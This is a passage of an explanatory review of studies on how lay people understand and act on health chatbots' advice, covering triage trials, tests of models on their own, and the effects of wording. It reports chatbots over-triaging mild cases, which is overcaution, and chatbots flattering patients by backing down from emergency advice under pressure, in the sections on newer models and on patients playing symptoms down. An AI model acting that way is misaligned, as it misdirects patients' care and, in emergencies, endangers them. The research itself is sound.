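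Plainer text is also not always shorter, though participants in the dispute tend to treat the two as the same thing. Like the plain answer about black stools, simplified radiology reports are often longer than the originals. Alabed and colleagues attribute this to the definitions and comparisons that models add, and warn that the extra text may overload readers. Cutting too much can also make a text harder to understand. Trienes and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Agrawal and Carpuat in which deletions were a major cause of poorer comprehension.

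Ribeiro and colleagues used GPT-4 to turn 60 CT reports into a short summary and a full-length plain version. Radiologists who read the lung cancer reports rated the summaries as more accurate, more complete and less likely to cause harm, while those who read the bowel cancer reports preferred the full-length versions on all three counts. A different group of only three radiologists read each set, so the split may reflect their tastes rather than the type of cancer.

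Three patient representatives read some of the reports and preferred the full-length versions overall. They may have preferred the plainer wording rather than the greater length, because the prompt for the full-length versions asked for wording that someone with no medical background could understand, while the prompt for the summaries asked for "professional language".

### Answers in layers

One way to reconcile the two sides is to put the essential advice first and let readers open the details if they want them. The man with black stools would first read that he should go to hospital now, when he should call an ambulance, and that he should not stop apixaban on his own. The details could cover why apixaban makes bleeding worse and what iron tablets do to stools. Any warning that would change what he does tonight should come first, because he may never open the details.

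Patients seem to like having both the full report and a summary. One representative at the London hospital wanted to read the full report and give the summary to their husband. Alabed and colleagues cite research in which patients asked for the original and simplified reports side by side, and suggest offering a concise summary with a detailed explanation.

There is much less evidence that layers improve understanding. Trienes and colleagues imagined their questions as highlights that readers could expand, but did not test them on readers. Google's trial came closer to testing layers because some participants saw both the original and the simplified text, but Guidroz and colleagues report those results only in supplementary charts and do not discuss them. Those participants also saw both texts from the start, so the trial could not show how many people would open a second layer or notice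 a warning inside it.

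## Do people choose the right care when a chatbot helps them?

A patient who understands a chatbot's answer still has to decide whether to stay at home, see a doctor or call an ambulance. Researchers call the chosen level of care the *disposition*. *CARE-Bench* (2026) notes that 41% of Americans who use AI for health information told KFF that a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

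In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots help people choose the right care. People who used a chatbot chose no better than people who used their usual sources, although the models alone could name a relevant diagnosis in almost every case.

### Ten invented patients

Between 21 August and 14 October 2024, the Oxford researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. Each participant read one or two of ten scenarios and imagined being the patient at home. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema with friends. Others describe a blood clot in the lungs, pneumonia, gallstones or a common cold. Three doctors revised the texts until they agreed on the best level of care for each. Every scenario also includes irrelevant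 details, such as the student's electrical engineering course, because real patients have to work out for themselves what matters.

Bean and colleagues randomly assigned 340 participants to GPT-4o, 343 to Llama 3 and 314 to Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The 301 in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. Participants with a chatbot could send it as many messages as they liked. Each group produced 600 responses.

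Participants answered two questions. In the first, they chose the service they needed: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, accident and emergency (A&E), or an ambulance. In the second, they named all the medical conditions they considered relevant to that choice. This answer counted as correct if it included at least one condition from a list that four other doctors had compiled, even if it also included wrong ones.

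For comparison, the researchers gave each model the full scenarios and the same two questions, with no participant in between.

| Share of responses | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
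| Model alone picks the right disposition | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks the right disposition | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and picked the right disposition in 56.3%. The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition, which works out to no more than about 48% of the control group's responses. None of the chatbot groups differed significantly from the control group on dispositions. Across all four groups, 43.0% of disposition choices were right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among five options.

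Bean and colleagues found that chatbots made no measurable difference to whether people chose the right care. With 600 responses per group, the margin of error on such a comparison is about six percentage points, so the study rules out a large benefit but not a small one. On their website, they write that people are "better off using online searches" or their own judgement, but this is true only of naming conditions.

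### Where the diagnoses went missing

GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases when it had the full scenario, but in only 65.7% of its conversations with participants. Fewer than 34.5% of its users then included one in their final answer. As a chain of probabilities, that is

94.7% × 69% × 53% ≈ 34.5%

Relevant conditions made it through the conversation 69% of the time, and users then recognised at most 53% of those that remained. The loss was 29 percentage points before a relevant condition appeared on screen and at least 31 points afterwards.

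Part of the early loss arose because participants left out symptoms or models misread their messages. Some of it may not be a failure, because the researchers asked the model directly for relevant conditions when they tested it alone. A participant could instead ask what to do, and a sensible reply might not name a disease.

The later loss is more relevant to comprehension because participants had the information in front of them. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of them were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 in their final answers, and 38.7% of those were correct. Random picks from the chatbot's suggestions would have been right 34% of the time, so participants chose only slightly better than chance.

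Participants did not have to choose among GPT-4o's suggestions, because the question asked for all relevant conditions. A participant who copied down everything it had suggested would have scored about 66%. Participants may have thought the question asked for only the most likely condition, or dismissed the alarming ones, or typed one name and moved on. Bean and colleagues suggest that participants may be unable to identify the best suggestions. That is plausible, but the study included no comprehension questions about the chatbot's answers, so we cannot tell from its data whether participants failed to understand a suggestion or did not believe it.

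Where the loss occurred also depended on the model. With Llama 3, the loss was 32 points before the chatbot's answer and at least 32 after it. With Command R+, it was 18 points before and at least 39 after. A better interview would therefore have helped users of Llama 3 more than users of Command R+, who mostly needed help with the answers they had already received.

### The smaller gap in choosing care

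Models alone and models with users differed by at least 60 percentage points on conditions but only about 12 or 13 on dispositions (the choice of care). For Llama 3, the difference on dispositions could have been due to chance.

One reason is that a patient can choose the right care without the right diagnosis. If the student with the sudden headache thinks it is a migraine but is worried enough to get the right emergency help, he has answered the question about his condition wrong but still made the choice of care that could save his life.

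The other reason is that the models themselves often recommended the wrong care, so there was less correct advice to lose. If every participant had conveyed the whole scenario, understood the reply perfectly and copied the model's recommendation, on average 44 out of 100 would still have chosen the wrong care. In the experiment, about 57 out of 100 did. This comparison is rough, because participants were sometimes right where the model was wrong, but it suggests that failures of communication and comprehension account for a minority of the wrong choices. The share is larger for GPT-4o, which was wrong in only 35 cases out of 100 when tested alone, while its users were wrong in at least 56.

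The Oxford result is therefore strong evidence that people fail to adopt a chatbot's correct diagnosis, but weaker evidence that they fail to adopt its correct advice about where to seek care. The models gave correct advice about where to seek care only a little more than half the time.

When participants chose the wrong level of care, it was more often not urgent enough than too urgent. This was true of both the control group and the chatbot users. Users of GPT-4o and Llama 3 chose slightly more urgent care than the control group, but the difference could be due to chance. The main score treats all errors alike, so a participant who chose A&E for a case that needed an ambulance got zero, the same as one who chose self-care.

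### How close is this to being ill at home?

None of the participants had the symptoms they were describing. Bean and colleagues used written cases to avoid putting anyone at risk, and they acknowledge that this leaves out the stress and urgency of a real illness. Stress might make a patient communicate worse. But a woman with a painful calf can press on it when the chatbot asks where it hurts, while a participant can only reread the case. The written case is also tidier than what a patient starts with, because someone has already noticed the symptoms and written them down in order.

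Participants received £2.25, which may have encouraged them to finish quickly. The control group received the same amount, so low pay alone cannot explain why that group did better at naming conditions. Low pay could still have held the chatbot users back if a useful conversation takes more effort than a search.

The study compares chatbots with good sources, search engines and the NHS website, rather than with no help. A chatbot might do more for people whose health service has no comparable site. All ten scenarios involved fairly common conditions whose symptoms can be described without technical words. Results could differ for rare diseases, where an ordinary search is more likely to mislead.

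The most obvious objection is that OpenAI and Meta have since replaced GPT-4o and Llama 3 with much more capable models. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether people using them will also do better, because they found that neither exam questions nor simulated patients predicted how real users fared.

### A trial without the conversation

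An earlier trial in Berlin helps to separate the steps because participants did not talk to the chatbot themselves. In March 2024, 600 people living in Germany each read one of 27 cases based on real patients' own descriptions and chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care. They then saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom checker that asks structured questions, and chose again. The researchers had entered the cases themselves, so no symptoms were left out.

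| Correct choices | Before advice | After advice |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, all cases | 54.8% | 54.2% |
| ChatGPT, self-care cases | 16.3% | 8.1% |
| Ada, all cases | 53.2% | 64.5% |
| Ada, self-care cases | 13.1% | 36.9% |

ChatGPT's advice made no overall difference to how often people chose the right care, even though ChatGPT had all the information. Most people (83%) kept their original choice after reading the advice, and those who changed it mostly moved to more urgent care. That may have helped in emergencies, where correct choices rose from 68% to 91%, but so few people had an emergency case that the rise could be due to chance. It clearly led to worse choices in self-care cases, where participants were already too cautious and ChatGPT made them more so.

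The improvement with Ada shows that lay people do use advice from a machine and can make better choices when that advice is good. But participants saw only Ada's results page, so the trial did not test whether people can get that advice from Ada by themselves.

The Berlin researchers also interviewed 24 people while they used the tools. Some who saw a list of very different possible diagnoses said they would go straight to a doctor because they could not sort it out themselves. People in the Oxford study did almost the reverse. They reduced the list to one or two conditions and tended to choose care that was not urgent enough. Both groups apparently had trouble using a list of possibilities, but seeing a doctor is a much safer response to that confusion than picking a harmless explanation.

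Ada's success is weak evidence about symptom checkers in general. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (2025), a systematic review of 19 studies, found that the apps' self-triage accuracy ranged from 11.5% to 90.0%. In a study described in *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, Ada itself over-triaged, recommending more urgent care than necessary, in 57.1% of cases.

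In the 2025 review, language models scored between 57.8% and 76.0%, and lay people without help scored between 47.3% and 62.4%. The ranges overlap, so the best-performing lay people would have gained nothing by following the weakest models, however clear their answers were.

### Newer models tested alone

Tests of self-triage show less progress in newer models than one might expect. If these models gave much better advice, the Oxford and Berlin results would be out of date in one important respect, because people would have more correct advice to use.

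In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) tested 22 OpenAI models on 45 real cases, running each case ten times per model. Two doctors had judged that two cases were emergencies, 30 needed a doctor's appointment and 13 were suitable for self-care. The most accurate model, o1-mini from 2024, chose the right level of care in 74% of its answers. GPT-5.2 with reasoning, tested in January 2026, was right in 52% of its 450 answers, and all but one of its 217 errors were too cautious.

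Kopka and Feufel got similar figures in a second set of tests, reported in *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice Using Prompts*. They used the same cases and a standard prompt that asked for one of the three levels of care.

| Model | Date of test | Correct dispositions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2025 | 65.3% |
| o3 | May 2025 | 70.7% |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | February 2026 | 64.0% |
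| GPT-5.1 Thinking | February 2026 | 70.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | February 2026 | 57.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | February 2026 | 52.0% |

As a baseline, a program that replied "see a doctor" to everybody would be right in 30 of the 45 cases (67%), and only two of the six models in the table beat that. Such a program would be dangerous because it would send both emergencies to an ordinary appointment, whereas every model in this second set of tests recognised both emergencies every time with the standard prompt. Two emergencies are too few to show that the models are safe. The low scores come from mild cases. Across the ten models that Kopka and Feufel tested, only 13.4% of answers to self-care cases correctly recommended self-care.

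It is debatable whether this caution is an error. The cases come from people who were worried enough to write to an online doctor, and a cautious doctor who cannot examine the patient may also suggest an appointment. But as Marvin Kopka points out in HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System*, giving everyone the same advice doesn't help anyone decide. It also costs money and takes up appointments, and a patient who has twice seen a doctor unnecessarily on a chatbot's advice may ignore that advice the third time.

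Some of the models' caution depends on the prompt. When Kopka and Feufel told the models to compare each case with typical ones and to imagine carrying out the decision, their accuracy on self-care cases rose to 29.8%, while their accuracy on emergencies barely changed. Few patients would think to write such a prompt, but a developer could build it into the chatbot.

The advice can also change from one attempt to the next. According to HealthCapital, GPT-5 was right on some attempts and wrong on others in 42% of cases. Two people with the same symptoms who send the same message could therefore get different advice, with no way of knowing it.

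### Did ChatGPT Health miss half of all emergencies?

Recent tests have found too little caution as well as too much. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues had put 960 prompts to it for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). The study log lists a version of gpt-5-mini as the underlying model. In non-urgent cases, 64.8% of answers recommended more urgent care than patients needed, which fits the Berlin findings. But in emergencies, 51.6% of answers advised patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when they should have gone to an emergency department.

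The second figure is based on very few cases. The 64 emergency answers came from four vignettes, each in 16 versions, that covered only two illnesses. These were a severe asthma attack, which accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In a separate check with strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the body's main artery, ChatGPT Health made no such errors in 128 answers.

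Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, then gave the basic version of each vignette to six newer models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They varied the wording of the question and the form of the answer. Across all 60 vignettes, 79% to 84% of the models' triage recommendations were acceptable. On the four emergency vignettes, the results depended heavily on the format.

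| How the question and answer were written | Emergency under-triage |
|---|---|
| Original exam-style prompt, answer as a letter from A to D | 17% |
| Patient's own style, answer in free text | 50% |
| Patient's own style, answer as a single letter | 21% |

None of the free-text answers told an emergency patient to wait for days, although these answers look the worst. All the supposed failures recommended being seen the same day, which had to be scored as "within 24 to 48 hours". For ketoacidosis without laboratory results, the typical advice was to check glucose and ketones (acids the body makes from fat) immediately, get seen that day, and go to an emergency department if the readings were high or impossible to obtain. A doctor who reviewed 23 difficult answers rated 20 as safe. The doctor also did not accept that the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences, necessarily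 needed an emergency department.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that the headline rate depends largely on the test format. They also withdrew their earlier claim that natural conversation "rescues" triage, because patient-style questions with free-text answers scored slightly worse overall than the exam-style prompt. Because each format produced a new answer, their design cannot fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how the scale records it.

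In 60% of the free-text answers, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on something the patient had to check or report. A man with diabetes who has a meter and knows what ketones are can follow such a plan. Another man may read "get seen today", phone his surgery, accept a five o'clock appointment and never reach the sentence about the emergency department. A doctor can reasonably call the answer safe, but the patient's safety still depends on how he handles the conditional advice. Neither scoring method captures this problem, and no lay people took part in the test.

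Patients can't rely on a chatbot's stated confidence to spot bad advice. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots recommended less urgent care than emergency cases needed in 23 answers, and reported high confidence in all of them.

### Newer trials with lay people

More recent studies have tested newer models with large numbers of people, but they mostly measure outcomes other than which care people choose. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google study that ran in the Fitbit app from June 2025 to April 2026. Its 13,917 participants described their own symptoms, so the objection about imaginary illness does not apply. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five chatbots built on Gemini. One let the user lead the conversation, as ordinary chatbots do, and the other four asked for more information before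 settling on a list of possible diagnoses.

The chatbots that asked questions were about 28% more accurate on average, judged against diagnoses that participants had received from a clinician. Accuracy was similar whether the chatbots asked fixed medical-history questions or made up questions as they went along (77.5% and 72.1%, counting a case as correct if the right diagnosis was among the top five).

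This suggests that much of the loss before the answer is avoidable. But at least half of the loss for GPT-4o in the Oxford study came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition, which doesn't support Breda and colleagues' stronger claim that the poor results were largely due to incomplete or misleading information from users. A top-five list could make that later loss worse, because it counts as a success even when the right diagnosis is fifth, and the Oxford participants had trouble with lists of two or three.

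*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) reports another Google trial, offered to 5,960 US adults, of using a chatbot to prepare for a medical appointment. People given a specially designed assistant more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask than people using a chatbot given minimal instructions. The participants were already going to see a clinician, so the trial did not test whether a chatbot helps someone decide to go.

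Huazhong University of Science and Technology's trial, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, tested this directly with 6,360 participants, almost five times as many as the Oxford trial. Each participant read one of 48 vignettes, named up to three possible causes, and chose between immediate care, a doctor within a day, a doctor within a week, and care at home. They then used either DeepSeek (v3 or r1) or a search engine and answered again. Data collection ran from 27 April to 1 July 2025. The registry lists the trial as completed but gives no results.

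The design improves on Oxford's in two ways. Because everyone answers before and after getting help, the team can count how many people a chatbot moves from a wrong choice to a right one, and how many from a right one to a wrong one. The team also gave the vignettes to 33 experienced physicians, so readers will be able to judge how hard the cases are.

The exclusion rules could favour the chatbot, though. The researchers excluded DeepSeek users who finished in under six minutes, but search-engine users only if they finished in under three. They also excluded people who answered "don't know". Although a chatbot conversation takes longer than a search, a person who reads the first lines of an answer, feels reassured and stops after five minutes is behaving much as a patient might at home. This trial would count that person only if they were in the search-engine group.

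## How does the way a patient asks change the advice?

A doctor who hears "my calf is sore" will ask when it started and whether the patient has travelled. A chatbot may answer straight away, so its advice depends heavily on what the patient puts in the first message. If the woman with the swollen calf gardened after her flight, she might type "Is it normal for your leg to ache after gardening?" A reply about strained muscles would answer that question correctly but could leave her at home with a blood clot.

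### What patients leave out

Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations from the Oxford study, one for each combination of model and scenario, to find out why people did so poorly with chatbots. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the information needed to identify the condition. Seven of these participants mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked, but the other nine apparently never did. One participant with the gallstones scenario didn't tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, details that could have pointed to gallstones. The participants had a written description of their symptoms, so they probably left things out because they didn't know which details mattered.

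Several participants mainly asked closed questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?" A chatbot can truthfully reply that stress causes headaches without mentioning other causes. In two conversations, the model's reply focused on a single term from the participant's message, "pre-eclampsia" in one and "Saudi Arabia" in the other, although neither was central to the case.

Two participants played the student with the sudden headache, which in the scenario is caused by a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). Both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as an extreme case of inconsistency, but only one participant mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. Sudden onset is the classic sign of this kind of bleed,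 so the omission may explain much of the difference in advice. Even without that detail, the advice to lie down was inappropriate, since a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis.

Missing information can also make advice too cautious. Ramaswamy and colleagues gave ChatGPT Health two versions of each case, one with only symptoms and history and one that added test results and measurements. One case described a 24-year-old with a three-day sore throat that could be managed at home. Without test results, 13 of 16 answers recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. With a negative strep test and a normal blood count, all 16 recommended staying at home. Across the non-urgent cases, adding results reduced the share of overly urgent answers from 95.3% to 34.4%. Few people have such results when deciding whether to see a doctor, so some of the caution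 that researchers count as over-triage may be a sensible response to missing information.

### The same symptoms in different words

Other experiments keep the symptoms the same and change only how the patient describes them. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested nine such changes on questions from 61 invented cancer patients and on 147 health posts from Reddit. They left out conditions where gender matters medically. Some changes were mechanical, such as typing errors or extra spaces. For others, a language model rewrote the message in uncertain or "colourful" (emotional and exaggerated) language, or swapped or removed the patient's gender. The researchers gave every version to GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and Palmyra-Med, a medical model, and recorded whether each answer advised the patient to manage at home.

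Because a model's advice can change even when the message does not, the researchers subtracted that background rate:

Effect of wording = (share of cases that switch to self-care after rewording) − (share that switch when the model answers the original message again)

| Change to the message | Extra switches to self-care (percentage points) | Extra wrong switches (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
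| Colourful language | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| All lower case | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Gender swapped | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| All upper case | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| Extra spaces | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Exclamation marks | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Gender removed | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Uncertain language | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Typing errors | 1.0 | 1.8 |

The last column covers only the cases for which the researchers had a clinician's answer, so its values can exceed those in the column before it. The paper gives averages of 4.6 and 4.1 points, although the simple means of the nine rows are 3.8 and 3.6. Either way, about one extra patient in 25 would switch to self-care. The increase in switches for typing errors could be due to chance.

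These figures count only changes towards less care. Rewording also pushed some answers towards more care, and overall accuracy stayed about the same. The experiment therefore shows that irrelevant wording makes advice less stable, and that some of the people affected are wrongly advised to stay at home.

Women fared worse than men particularly in advice about whether to see a clinician. After most of the changes, the models wrongly stopped recommending a visit more often for female patients. Gaps also appeared when Gourabathina and colleagues removed all mention of gender and grouped the patients by the gender each model inferred from the remaining text. The models may have been responding to ways of writing that they associate with women.

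One weakness of such experiments is that a rewrite can accidentally change the medical content. For their tests of triage prompts, Fraile Navarro and colleagues asked a language model to put 60 cases into a patient's own words without adding or removing facts. A physician checked the rewrites and found that 8 had changed the content or the urgency, so the team replaced them. Gourabathina's team also checked its rewrites by hand, but a few missed errors could explain part of a four-point effect.

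A follow-up, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), dealt with this by asking ten physicians to judge the reworded cases too. No physician saw two versions of the same case. The researchers then looked only at cases in which the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same after rewording. Rewording still reduced accuracy by 1.3 points for MedGemma 27B, about 3.5 for both GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, 13.0 for Qwen2.5 32B and 14.2 for DeepSeek-R1 32B.

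In the follow-up, however, models recommended unnecessary care more often than doctors, and rewording often made this worse. This finding and the earlier shift towards self-care can both be true, because the earlier figures excluded changes towards more care and came from different models. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, so the size and direction of the effect in current chatbots are uncertain.

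### When patients play their symptoms down

Patients often include an opinion when they describe their symptoms, such as "My friend said it's nothing serious." Ramaswamy and colleagues put a remark like this, or occasionally a falsely alarming one, into half of their prompts. In cases where doctors considered two levels of urgency reasonable, ChatGPT Health's recommendation shifted in 13.3% of answers when the prompt included such a remark and 3.3% when it didn't. The remarks had no significant effect in clear-cut cases.

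The chatbot changed how urgently it told patients to seek care four times as often when a friend had offered reassurance. Advisory Board's *How much can you trust an AI chatbot for triage?*, a briefing for health care managers, overstates this result by reporting that reassurance made the chatbot almost 12 times more likely to downplay symptoms. The figure of 11.7 is an odds ratio from a statistical model and covers shifts in both directions. Only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care, and 30 of the 32 that followed a remark stayed within the range the doctors accepted.

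A real patient may keep playing down symptoms for several messages. In *SIM-UT*, Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues (2026) tested this on three WhatsApp health chatbots from India, South Africa and Kenya. Each ran on MedGemma and on either ChatGPT or Claude. A language model played the patients, and local staff checked that they resembled the chatbots' real users.

Chatbots using either kind of model recognised emergencies in the first few messages but backed down when the patient played down the symptoms without giving any new facts. One chatbot agreed with a pregnant user that vaginal bleeding was "not a problem" because it had followed intercourse. Another agreed that a mother could wait until morning to take her child to a clinic, although the child had an ear infection and had developed a bad headache and sensitivity to light.

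Mittal and colleagues had to instruct the simulated patients to push back, because simulated patients are otherwise unrealistically cooperative. The examples therefore show that chatbots can give way under pressure, but not how often real patients would make them do so. Real patients do have reasons to argue, such as fear, the cost of care or the loss of a day's pay. In a longer conversation, they may mention a symptom they had forgotten, but they may also talk the chatbot out of good advice.

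### What the patient seems to know

Chatbots also adjust their explanations to who appears to be asking. In *The Biased Oracle* (November 2025), Yao, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 to write what a doctor might say when giving a diagnosis. The 156 prompts specified the patient's age, gender, region and education. Claude's explanations had a Flesch-Kincaid grade of about 6.8 for patients with no more than a high school diploma and 12.1 for patients with a medical degree. GPT-4o adapted less, from 8.3 to 11.2. Gender and region made little difference.

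The tone of the advice changed too. Yao and colleagues distinguished *affective empathy* (sharing a patient's feelings) from *cognitive empathy* (recognising them), and had GPT-4o and Claude score both from 1 to 3. Affective empathy was highest for Alzheimer's disease (about 2.2 to 3.0) and lowest for chronic heart disease (1.6 to 2.3). It was also lower for patients with a medical degree than for those with only a high school education. Cognitive empathy stayed close to the maximum for everyone. The scores are rough, because the two models agreed poorly when they rated the same text.

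Using simpler language for people with less education helps, but the models did so because the prompt stated the patient's education. Most patients don't mention theirs, so a chatbot would have to infer it from their wording. In *MIRA*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote several versions of 60 low-risk questions, such as who can have the HPV vaccine, in English and Chinese. Some versions used accurate medical terms and a clear structure, while others asked for the same information in less technical and less organised language. The researchers varied formality separately.

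The researchers tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and Llama 3.3 70B. On average, answers to the less technical questions left out more key information and gave fewer concrete next steps. Medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 answers, so a test of accuracy alone would have missed the difference.

The difference was small, about 0.10 points on a five-point scale for completeness and 0.08 for actionability. The choice of model mattered much more. DeepSeek and Llama differed by 0.75 points in completeness. Colloquial style alone did not make answers less complete, which suggests that patients can write casually but get slightly less complete answers if they don't know the medical terms. People with limited health literacy could therefore receive slightly less information and also understand less of it.

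### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

Much of the argument about ChatGPT Health is over whether the testers asked their questions realistically. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that it under-triaged 52% of emergencies, using a single prompt template. Its instructions were to give the level of urgency as one of four letters, rely only on the information in the message, and not ask questions.

OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health or how the company designed it to work. According to Advisory Board, a spokesperson said that users are meant to ask follow-up questions and give more context. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that their vignettes were an easy test, because real patients report their symptoms less completely. Which side is right depends on whether a conversation brings out the missing facts. In the Oxford sample, conversation did this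 for fewer than half of the participants who started with partial information, though a chatbot that asks better questions could improve on that.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues first tested the effect of the template on five newer models, using 17 scenarios of their own. The models answered correctly 63.6% of the time with the exam-style template and 70.1% of the time with patient-style messages, a gain of 6.4 points before rounding. For a severe asthma attack, they also kept the content identical and changed only the form of the answer.

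| Model | Correct with a single letter, out of 25 | Correct in free text, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 | 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 | 25 |

Three of the models recommended emergency care every time when they answered in their own words, but usually chose a less urgent option when they had to pick a multiple-choice letter. This is strong evidence that a forced choice can misrepresent a model's advice in a particular case. The overall gain of 6.4 points is harder to interpret, because the patient-style tests also removed the model's background instructions and some of the messages contained less information.

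The gain disappeared when the team later ran a test on Ramaswamy's original 60 vignettes. Patient-style messages with free-text answers scored 78.7%, slightly below the original template's 81.8%. Patient-style messages with single-letter answers scored highest, at 84.4%, so the patient's wording did not appear to lower scores.

ChatGPT Health had scored 80.0% on the same 60 basic vignettes, so the newer models were not clearly better. Newer models still miss some urgent cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* used questions about breathing problems and found under-triage in 4 of 50 high-risk answers from ChatGPT-5.5, 8 of 50 from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 of 50 from Grok 4.1.

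| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ramaswamy and colleagues, one template | Whether a single added detail, such as a friend's remark, changes the advice | Whether the error rates hold for other ways of asking |
| Fraile Navarro and colleagues, 17 new scenarios | That the form of the answer can reverse the result for one case | Which of several changes produced the overall gain |
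| Fraile Navarro and colleagues, the original 60 vignettes | How much the scores depend on format when the facts stay the same | Whether the advice itself changed or only its score |

All three tests stopped after one message and one answer, so none of them tested OpenAI's claim about follow-up questions. No patients read the answers, so the tests cannot show whether a person with asthma would have gone to hospital after reading the advice.

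### Psychiatric emergencies and milder cases

In mental health, chatbots recognise most emergencies but recommend overly urgent care for many milder problems. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* tested models including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, mostly in March 2026. They recommended immediate assessment in 392 of 415 answers to emergencies (94%). When a patient needed an appointment within a week, 80.4% of answers recommended care within 48 hours or immediately, and the other 19.6% were right. Across all levels of urgency, 763 of the 786 wrong answers were too urgent.

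Part of the problem is that these cases are hard to classify. Two clinicians rating the same case agreed only 63% of the time on average. The chatbots generally put the cases in a sensible order of urgency but set the threshold for urgent care too low. The chatbots that missed the fewest emergencies tended to exaggerate the urgency of other cases the most.

The form of the question and answer mattered less here than in the asthma case. Asking for a one-sentence recommendation instead of a letter raised accuracy from 53.2% to 58.9%, and the chatbots still recognised 96.2% of emergencies. Having a different model write the patients' messages changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. But all the messages contained every relevant fact and were typically longer than 500 words, and few people in a crisis would write messages like that.

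An irrelevant detail had a much larger effect on one of ChatGPT Health's safeguards. Ramaswamy and colleagues described a 27-year-old man who had thought about taking a lot of pills and wanted help. When the message covered only his symptoms and history, a banner with a link to a crisis line appeared with all 16 answers. When it also included normal blood test results, the banner appeared with none of the 16, although the results had nothing to do with his risk of suicide. In all 32 answers, ChatGPT Health advised him to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which the researchers considered acceptable, but without the banner he had no crisis link to use if he needed help sooner.

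## Do patients follow chatbot advice in real life?

Experiments with written cases show what people say they would do about somebody else's symptoms. Researchers have mostly studied what patients do about their own symptoms by asking them afterwards. A few trials have also measured behaviour, such as booking a vaccination or taking medicines.

### What people say they did

Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people recruited through Prolific, of whom 63 had used chatbots such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot for health information. Thirty of them (48.4%) had followed the advice and 12 (19.4%) had cross-checked it. The percentages imply that one of the 63 did not answer. With so few people, the true share who follow chatbot advice could plausibly be from 36% to 61%.

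Both rates were lower than for search engines, health websites, forums and social media, even though people rated the quality and trustworthiness of these sources about equally. One possible reason is that many chatbot users wanted an explanation rather than advice. An explanation of a lab value, for example, may contain no advice to follow. The survey doesn't show whether the advice was right, so some people may have been right to ignore it.

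Larger polls have measured whether people then saw a clinician. In KFF's poll from February and March 2026, 58% of those who had asked AI about their physical health followed up with a doctor or other provider, and 42% of those who had asked about their mental health followed up with a mental health professional. Young people were less likely to follow up. Among all adults under 30, 36% had asked about physical health and 21% had asked but not followed up, so more than half of the young people who asked did not follow up with a clinician. Many of them probably had no need to, and the poll doesn't show whether the chatbot influenced their decision.

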